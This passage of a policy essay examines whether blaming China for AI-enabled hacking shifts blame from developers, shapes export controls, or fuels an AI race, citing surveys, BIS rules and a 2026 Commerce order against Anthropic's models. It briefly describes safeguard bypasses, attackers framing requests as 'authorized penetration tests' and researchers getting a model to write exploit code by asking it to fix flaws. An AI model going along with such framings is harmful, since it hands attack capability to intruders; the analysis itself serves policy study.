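Neither article includes measurements, and a lawyer who advises companies on breaches has reason to urge caution. But Egan's clients had money at stake and evidently believed that a foreign culprit would make them look better. Some outsiders have suspected the same. The Outline's *Hacked American businesses are using China as a scapegoat* reported that some people were sceptical after an investigation attributed a breach at the health insurer Anthem to a nation state.

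### The board that blamed Microsoft anyway

The Cyber Safety Review Board's April 2024 report on the breach of Microsoft's cloud is the best counterexample to the first premise. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify that someone has logged in. It let them forge the digital passes that give access to a mailbox, without knowing anyone's password. They read email at 22 organisations, according to TechTarget (2024). One of the accounts belonged to Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary.

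The US Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that the group behind the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack was affiliated with China. It also concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the board criticised Microsoft for a lack of sincerity about what the company knew of the breach.

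Part of the board's reasoning was that so many customers depend on Microsoft and trust it with their data. This suggests why naming a state can sometimes make things worse for a company. A company that stores cabinet members' email should expect foreign spies to target it, so naming China as the attacker doesn't explain why the company's security was weak.

The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. Storm-0558 used a key stolen from Microsoft to get into accounts on Microsoft's own service. GTG-1002 used Claude Code to get into other organisations' systems, so Anthropic was more like the maker of a drill used by burglars. People may forgive a toolmaker more easily than a company whose own service was breached. Unlike a drill maker, though, Anthropic could monitor how its product was used, because Claude ran on Anthropic's service throughout the campaign.

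The board also had months to work on the case and the specific task of finding out what had gone wrong, advantages that most people judging an incident lack. President Biden had created it within the Department of Homeland Security by executive order in 2021. It could publish findings and make recommendations, but it could not issue subpoenas, fine a company or order changes. Its influence depended on companies' cooperation and on the embarrassment that a critical report could cause.

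The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The intrusions raised questions about the security of American telephone companies as well as China's conduct. Because of the dismissals, the public never got a report that might have divided the blame between China and the companies.

No other body seems to have taken over the board's job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, which is a different task from explaining a past incident. A congressional committee can demand documents and question executives, but few members have the technical knowledge or the time to reconstruct an intrusion. A regulator may also be able to compel evidence, but it will look for violations of the laws it enforces, and a developer can make a serious mistake without breaking any of them. The AI Security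 Review Board that Egan and Nie proposed would fill the gap.

Courts are a poor way to establish whether a developer is to blame. After OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said in the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that a criminal case was unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had been at least reckless. A civil lawsuit might uncover more, but the companies could settle before the evidence became public.

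This suggests that naming a state protects a developer mainly when nobody independent examines what the developer did, which is a narrower claim than the first premise. Investigators identified Microsoft's errors, and the company got much of the blame. In the Claude Code case, the main evidence about the safeguards came from the company that had built them, and the three House chairmen called the safeguards strong.

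### What survey experiments show

A survey experiment could test the first premise directly by giving randomly chosen groups accounts of an AI incident that differ only in who the attacker is, then asking how much the developer was to blame. No published experiment seems to have done this, but several have tested something close to it.

Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of lethal and nonlethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. The reports made people feel more threatened, which increased their support for strict cybersecurity regulation. Those who saw a lethal attack tended to favour requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw a nonlethal one were more supportive of government oversight.

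Fear of an attack can create support for regulation, which is a problem for the displacement argument. But the researchers compared types of attack rather than who was responsible. The policies they considered could limit citizens' privacy and civil liberties, and someone who wants the government to monitor networks more closely may have no opinion about how AI companies should test their models.

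An attribution can also change whom people blame only if they believe it. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) ran two survey experiments on how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Both Democrats and Republicans responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. That might help a company's accusation if people regard the company as independent. Anthropic had expert knowledge of its own logs, but it was hardly independent because it had made the tool the attacker used. Leal and Musgrave did not test an accuser in that position.

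Public reaction also depends on which country is accused. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that when it is unclear who was responsible, people fall back on what they already think of the suspect and give a rival country less benefit of the doubt than an ally. A cautious phrase such as "China-linked" may therefore affect American opinion almost as much as a firm accusation. Even so, Ryan Shandler, who worked on the research, said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation.

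In another study, Shandler (2023) surveyed 3,036 people in three countries and found that the attacker's identity affected whether they called an attack "cyberterrorism". But these experiments measured opinions of the attacker, the accusation or the government's response, not of the company whose product the attacker had used.

In August 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible when AI systems got into other organisations' computers during internal testing, a case with no foreign culprit. Fifty-six percent chose the company that had built and deployed the system, 14 percent chose individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent chose the government, and 7 percent chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. Nearly two-thirds wanted AI companies to be legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Sixty-one percent wanted stricter government regulation of testing,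 while 24 percent favoured self-regulation.

Testing the first premise requires comparing these figures with those from a similar poll about an attack by foreign spies, with the spies among the possible answers. Fewer respondents would almost certainly name the company in that poll, if only because they had to pick one main culprit and would have an obvious new candidate. A pollster would have to let people blame several parties at once to learn whether they thought better of the company.

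For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited British and American participants online and had them read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. The participants then rated how much each party was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

In one version, a user named Henry Brown asked the AI to make money quickly, and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. In another, Brown ordered the hack. A later experiment added a developer that knew from its own safety tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. A different group of people read each version, and the table gives their average blame ratings.

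| Party | User made an innocent request; no developer mentioned | User ordered the hack; no developer mentioned | User ordered the hack; developer ignored its test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 87 | 88 |
| AI system | 74 | 47 | 49 |
| Developer | – | – | 78 |

Participants blamed the AI less when a malicious user was involved. Its rating fell by about 26 points, a large effect (0.86, where 0.8 usually counts as large). But they still gave the developer a blame rating of 78, only ten points below the man who had ordered the crime, and thought the developer was better placed than the user to foresee the harm. They blamed the user just as much whether or not they knew the developer had been careless, so they were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

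In another version, the user's request was innocent and the developer had failed to test the AI properly. Participants' ratings of the developer did not differ significantly from those in the malicious-user version. If a malicious attacker took blame off the developer, the rating should have been lower when the user ordered the hack.

This is the best experimental evidence against the first premise, but it has serious weaknesses. The two versions differed in the developer's conduct as well as the user's. Releasing a system after a worrying test result may seem worse than not testing it properly, and that could have hidden a fall in blame caused by the malicious user. The attacker was also a private citizen, not a hostile government. People might defend an American company against China out of national loyalty, which wouldn't apply to an attacker like Henry Brown.

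The groups were also fairly small, at about 80 people each. The number needed in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*² / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the difference in average ratings and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. For the developer's blame in the version with the malicious user, *σ* was about 29. With 80 people in each group, *δ* comes to about 13 points. If the malicious user had reduced the developer's blame by five or ten points, the experiment would probably have missed it.

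Participants were also told that investigators had found the developer at fault. People who hear about a real incident seldom have such a finding, especially in the first few weeks, when politicians are deciding what to say about it. Carro and Lagnado's result is therefore more relevant to the Microsoft breach after the board's report than to the Claude Code campaign in November 2025.

A direct test would separately vary who the attacker was (the Chinese government, a criminal gang or someone unknown) and whether participants learned about a specific failure by the developer or heard nothing about its conduct. If naming China reduced the developer's blame only among people who had heard nothing, an independent investigation might be enough to keep blame from shifting away from the developer. Reliably detecting a five-point drop would take about 530 people in each group compared.

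## Whether blame leads to export controls

Blaming a foreign state could change which policies people support even if it does not excuse the developer. The displacement argument relies on the assumption that people choose remedies to match the cause they perceive, so export controls should become more popular when someone blames China for an AI-enabled attack. If that is right, we would expect officials to cite such attacks when they tighten controls, and to tighten controls more after an attribution than they were already planning to.

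### What Anthropic asked the Senate for

Anthropic made the connection itself. On 2 December 2025, less than three weeks after disclosing the Claude Code campaign, it sent Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, to testify before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the senators that the stakes of competition with China were "no longer conjecture or speculative", and offered the campaign as proof. He made four recommendations:

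- Keep strict controls on advanced AI chips, and refuse to sell China Nvidia's H200 or anything else close to its newer Blackwell generation.
- Tighten controls on chip-making tools, and persuade allies to match them.
- Stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by using chips remotely, and consider barring them from the most advanced American models.
- Agree voluntary standards with allies, under which developers would test their models before release and publish the results.

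The campaign was only loosely connected to these requests. Chhabra's remedy for AI-enabled hacking was better AI for defenders. The campaign supported the controls only through a longer argument, which someone could accept in full without having heard of GTG-1002. The argument was that AI can do the work of whole teams of hackers and will soon matter as much in other intelligence and military work, so the United States needs to stay ahead, and that chips are what China most lacks.

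Much of what he asked for also predated the case. The broad chip controls dated from 2022, and the first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chip-making machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly for tighter chip controls in January 2025. In September 2025, the month in which it detected the campaign, Anthropic banned companies majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate. Chhabra said the ban was needed because Chinese firms were using foreign subsidiaries to access American AI while Chinese law could still force them to help the intelligence services. He did not mention the campaign as a reason.

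Anthropic had a commercial interest in these requests too. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and an industry-wide ban would make its American competitors give up customers that Anthropic had already turned away.

Chhabra wanted binding limits on China and voluntary standards for developers, which fits the displacement argument. The standards also had a competitive purpose, because he expected them to make allied countries prefer American models. But the hearing was about China, and a foreign relations committee is an odd place to propose domestic regulation. Two weeks later, his colleague Logan Graham told the House committee that large developers should have to disclose their tests.

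### What each control would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. It applies a "presumption of denial" to some chips, meaning that it normally refuses, and decides case by case on others. In May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too (summarised by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026).

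Chip controls would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the group used Claude over the internet and needed no advanced chips of its own. A shortage of chips in China might make American models more attractive to Chinese hackers, although there is no evidence that the group chose Claude for this reason.

Controls on chip-making tools apply a stage earlier in production. The best-known tools, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot legally buy them. Chhabra considered tools the most durable source of leverage, because a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but can't make more without the right machines. These controls take years to affect how much computing power China has, so they could not have interrupted a campaign already under way.

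A Chinese company can get round both kinds of control by renting computing power abroad. It might train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this by requiring some chip suppliers to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs one if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

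"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the number of H200s needed to reach the threshold is

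12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

Chhabra said leading developers were assembling hundreds of thousands of chips, so any serious attempt to train a frontier model would far exceed the threshold. But a hacker who only wants to run an existing open model may need just a server or two. The rule also wouldn't affect the China-linked hackers whom Google caught installing open models on cloud networks they had broken into, since no supplier could know in advance.

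Export controls can apply to a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training, or to the model's use over the internet, during which the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Biden administration announced a control on the weights of some advanced closed models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). As far as anyone knows, GTG-1002 never had Claude's weights, so only a control on use could have affected its campaign.

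Even that might not have helped much, since Anthropic's own terms already prohibited direct use from China. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people can sign up for an AI service without stating their nationality, hide their location with a cheap privacy tool, or get an American to pass on the answers. Michael Aaron Cody, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, argued that no export restriction could have prevented the campaign, because the attackers posed as a legitimate security company running authorised tests.

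Cody overstates the point a little. The threat of criminal penalties would have given Anthropic more reason to check who its customers were, and those checks might have delayed the group or made it choose another model. But a nationality check would not have stopped an American who told the same lie.

None of these controls can take back an open Chinese model that people have already downloaded. At best, chip controls might delay the next one or make it less capable. In the campaign that Hunt.io uncovered, Claude Code ran the commands and a DeepSeek model did the reasoning. A ban on access could have deprived the attackers of Claude Code, but they could probably have replaced it.

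Supporters of export controls can fairly reply that nobody designed them to stop individual attacks. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) expanded the chip controls, its stated aim was to restrict China's access to technologies it needed to modernise its military. By that standard, the controls succeed if China's armed forces and spy services have worse AI several years from now than they would have had without them. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers were probably making about a hundred times as many of the American designs. Even Cody accepted that restrictions on lithography machines had slowed China down.

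James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, was more skeptical of controls in general. He warned that poorly targeted controls encourage foreign competitors, and noted that China had recently announced two or three programs that it claimed could find software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos model. If that claim is true, controls on American models would deny China little.

The long-run defence of chip controls is good, but it weakens the displacement argument. Someone who wants to limit China's military power for the next decade doesn't need a particular hacking campaign as a reason, and would have wanted the same controls even if GTG-1002 had turned out to be a criminal gang.

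### What the government did after the attribution

Within two weeks of Chhabra's testimony, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which Chhabra had asked the government not to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

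Under the rule, sellers must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and they may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, and buyers must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. BIS justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. It did not mention AI-enabled hacking in its explanation.

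The government loosened its most important export control even though Anthropic had just blamed China for what it called an unprecedented attack and members of both parties had accepted the claim. This is the best evidence against the simple view that blame leads to export controls. The attribution may still have made some legislators more hostile to the sales. Two Democrats criticised the sales at the House hearing on 17 December, although they might have done so without the Claude Code campaign.

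Blaming China can also lead politicians to ask more of AI companies. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine companies about the danger of Chinese espionage. They asked how the companies vetted their staff, whether they could keep model weights safe from Chinese hackers, and whether they would tell the government about a theft (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They also asked what a company would do if one of its models acted against its operator's wishes in a way that threatened national security.

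None of the senators' questions concerned export controls. They asked about security standards and incident reporting, which are closer to safety regulation than to trade policy, though they were seeking information rather than proposing a law. However, they were worried about theft from AI companies, so they had a more obvious reason to ask about the companies' defences than legislators worried about the misuse of a product would have.

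On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Chhabra had alleged to the Senate nine months earlier that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to make up for their shortage of chips.

Export controls are much better suited to the copying alleged here than to attacks carried out with AI, such as the GTG-1002 campaign. A company has to collect large numbers of a model's answers to distil it, so cutting off the company's access would address the problem directly, provided the developer could tell which customers were working for that company. Blaming China for copying may therefore increase support for controls on models more than blaming it for hacking does.

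The November rule on remote access tightened controls substantially. Besides the duty on suppliers of data centres, it requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. The announcement came within days of the FBI's notice about the hacking tool Artex, but it does not mention Artex or any attack.

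In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) quoted the rule's stated aim, which was to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. Johnson's own interpretation was that the restrictions reflected growing worry about hacking and biological weapons. Morrison Foerster's lawyers pointed instead to concern about chips reaching China illegally and the prospect of close scrutiny from Congress. Johnson also mentioned reports that some Nvidia chips from deals worth $12 billion with a company called Megaspeed may have ended up in China.

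The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's control on model weights, which the Trump administration had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. If officials had concluded from the Claude Code campaign that foreigners should not get hold of American models, they would probably have kept or replaced that control. They did keep the more general power they had used against Anthropic in June.

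In early December 2026, Congress was considering further chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. The proposal was in the bill by 3 December, a day before unnamed officials told The New York Times they had grown more confident of China's role in the Artex breaches. It therefore wasn't a response to that story, though earlier reports about the breaches may have won it some votes.

The timing of these decisions and BIS's stated reasons for its two rules fit a long contest over computing power better than a series of reactions to attacks. Officials don't always give their real reasons, and an attack can make an existing proposal easier to defend. Anthropic tried to use one this way in the Senate. That effect is probably real, but it is much too small to support the premise, and it did not stop the H200 sales.

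### The order of June 2026

The clearest case of fear of AI-enabled hacking leading to an export control began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an American company.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

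At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. This was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security noted that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

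Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

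That risk was also Lutnick's stated reason. But he gave no basis for believing it had arisen, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details. It understood from conversations with officials that the directive was really prompted by the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which it described as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

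Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic chose the tests, and it wanted its product back on sale. But if the results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained nothing from Fable that a Chinese model could not provide, at least by the method in the report.

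More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Cody and R Street objected that the order did not restrict GPT-5.5, which Britain's AI Security Institute had found completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Cody concluded that the order had deprived American defenders of a useful tool without denying attackers much.

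Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet was an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had written in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a competitor might distil the model from its answers. But the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce asking what facts showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At least one company sued over the order on 23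 June.

Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Cody, who criticised both decisions, thought the evidence did not establish that the government was retaliating.

Few prominent people outside the administration defended the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the department had not needed to consult other agencies before issuing it. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

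A stronger defence is that taking the model away for less than three weeks was a reasonable precaution. Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Three days after the company put a version on general sale, officials learned that outsiders had got past the safeguards, and they could not immediately know how serious the problem was. The main difficulty with this defence is that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters. That should have made officials slower to assume the worst, although the Amazon report was new information.

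Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

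The episode gives only limited support to the idea that blame leads to export controls. Officials imposed an export control because they feared AI-enabled hacking, and they named China and Russia as the danger. But they were acting on a demonstration by American researchers, not on an attack they had blamed on a state. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described the order as part of a wider shift in which a small circle of officials decides, on national-security grounds, who may use the most advanced models.

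### An export control that limited a release at home

The June order worked as both an export control and a safety regulation, although the displacement argument rests on the two being alternatives. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore applied to a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as to a customer in Paris.

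Anthropic could comply with the export control only by withdrawing the models from everyone, so for almost three weeks the control had the same effect as an order to take an unsafe product off the market.

Anthropic then had to satisfy the government before it could sell the product again. It trained a new classifier to screen requests and reported that this blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said he was persuaded to lift the controls by Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for releasing these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

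A safety regulator might have asked for much the same. The new classifier also applies to American users. R Street called the order a mandatory approval system for new models, which the president had ruled out in an executive order ten days earlier. Other developers may have seen the order the same way. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not ideal.

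So a government worried about a hostile state may end up regulating a developer at home, whatever it calls the measure. Counting the June order only as an export control would overstate the evidence for displacement.

The order was still a poor substitute for safety regulation. Lutnick applied it to one company, published no criteria, and left comparable models on sale. He can also decide not to enforce Anthropic's commitments, because the company made them to get the order lifted and Congress had not written them into law. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical evidence.

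The effect on Americans also depended largely on how Anthropic ran its service. If developers learn to verify their customers' nationality, they could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. An American criminal could then keep using the model, and the developer would have less reason to fix the safeguards quickly.

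## Whether blame leads to racing

The third premise of the displacement argument is that rivalry with the accused state makes domestic limits on AI companies look like concessions to that state, which favours racing. Rivalry could have this effect without any incident, so the premise supports the argument only if an accusation adds to the effect.

American politicians and companies cited China as a reason not to regulate AI well before Anthropic blamed a Chinese group for the Claude Code campaign in November 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for spying and propaganda. In March OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".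 That spring, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose the race to China without it, but Congress did not pass the ban.

### The case for speed

An attack does give supporters of racing a reasonable new argument. A hostile state is already using AI to break into networks, and it will continue whatever American companies decide. Defenders need to find and fix flaws before the attackers reach them, so they need models at least as good as the attackers'. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the attackers will catch up, and American hospitals and power companies will be more exposed to attack because of a slowdown that Beijing never agreed to. Representative Morgan Luttrell made a short version of this argument at the December 2025 hearing, warning that everyone else would keep going.

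The argument is stronger when the hackers don't depend on American models, because a slowdown at American AI companies wouldn't deprive them of the models they use. Lee writes that the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malware. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

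A lead over attackers gives defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American defenders get a model that can find a certain kind of flaw nine months before Chinese hackers have an equally good one. If American developers slow down by three months and Chinese developers don't, the defenders have six months to fix those flaws instead of nine. The defenders would lose less time if Chinese developers were partly copying American models through distillation, because the slowdown would then delay the Chinese models too.

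Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in June 2024. He wanted the United States to race far enough ahead that it could later "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety at the most dangerous stage.

The Claude Code campaign is a poor example for either version. The hackers, GTG-1002, used an American model, so faster American AI development would have given them a better tool unless safeguards improved just as quickly. The attackers who got into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 bypassed their model's safeguards by calling the attack an "authorized penetration test", much as GTG-1002 had. Better safeguards might have hindered both groups, at least until they switched to another model.

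Finding flaws is also only part of defence. Anne Neuberger pointed out, when she worked at the National Security Agency, that network administrators already know of far more flaws than they have time to fix. A government can also arrange for defenders to get the best models early while keeping limits on general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The attack is therefore a good reason to get advanced models to defenders quickly, but a much weaker reason to drop testing or oversight.

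### What the critics say

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the language of racing was dangerous even if no race was under way. It could lead governments and developers to cut corners on safety and make rivals less willing to talk to each other. An actual race would bring more dangers, and so would winning it, because the winner might hold enormous power over everyone else.

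Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see little public evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

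Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government with a secret programme would not advertise it. China could also be competing hard in military AI or hacking without aiming at superintelligence. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the third premise could still be true, because it requires only that American leaders believe in the race or find it useful to say they do.

The three risks in the paper's title are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. A race makes war more likely because a state may strike first if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, and because faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It also makes AI harder to control because hurried developers have less time to make sure their systems pursue the intended goals.

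Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner, whose plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little interest in that from the Trump administration. They would prefer the two countries to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons.

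Abiri accepts that AI raises real national-security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and identifies three promises behind that belief.

**A lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too fast for any country to keep a lasting lead. He cites a measured gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good objection to giving up permanent rules for a temporary advantage. But supporters of racing can use the same figures to argue that a country with such a small lead could lose it during even a short slowdown.

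**Faster innovation.** Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with producing the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also benefited from subsidies, so the example shows that an industry can grow under strict rules, but not whether the rules held it back. A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model will slow them down by design.

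**Better security.** Abiri answers that deregulation gives adversaries the same dangerous tools. The Claude Code campaign, which became public after his article began circulating, fits this argument well, since a foreign group got its tool from an American company.

These critics and the supporters of racing are partly discussing different things. Rendall and colleagues are mainly worried about a race to superintelligence, while a legislator shaken by a hacking campaign may just want better defences next year. Someone could accept their whole paper and still want American companies to release better tools for finding flaws. But the two questions are hard to separate in practice, because the same companies build both kinds of system, often as a single model.

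### A model of two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how hostility and a technological lead affect safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

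A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads by *d*. The second team can win only if it accepts a safety level lower than the leader's by at least *d*. Winning this way is worth at most *s* − *d* to it, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore try to overtake if

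*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to *d*/*e*. If *d*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of a disaster rises with enmity, from 20 percent at an enmity of 0.25 to 60 percent at 0.5 and 80 percent at 1.

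Both sides of the debate can use this result, because blaming a foreign state may increase enmity, which makes the leader less safe, while export controls may widen the lead, which makes the leader safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on the second idea in January 2026. He wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

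But the controls may also make the rival more hostile. If they double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. In this model, controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. An accusation without controls can only reduce safety, because it may raise enmity but doesn't increase the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, it averages 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety sharply. A public report of an AI-enabled attack could therefore add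 to the danger just by revealing how capable a rival is. The Claude Code report revealed little about a rival's capability, since the group was using Anthropic's model.

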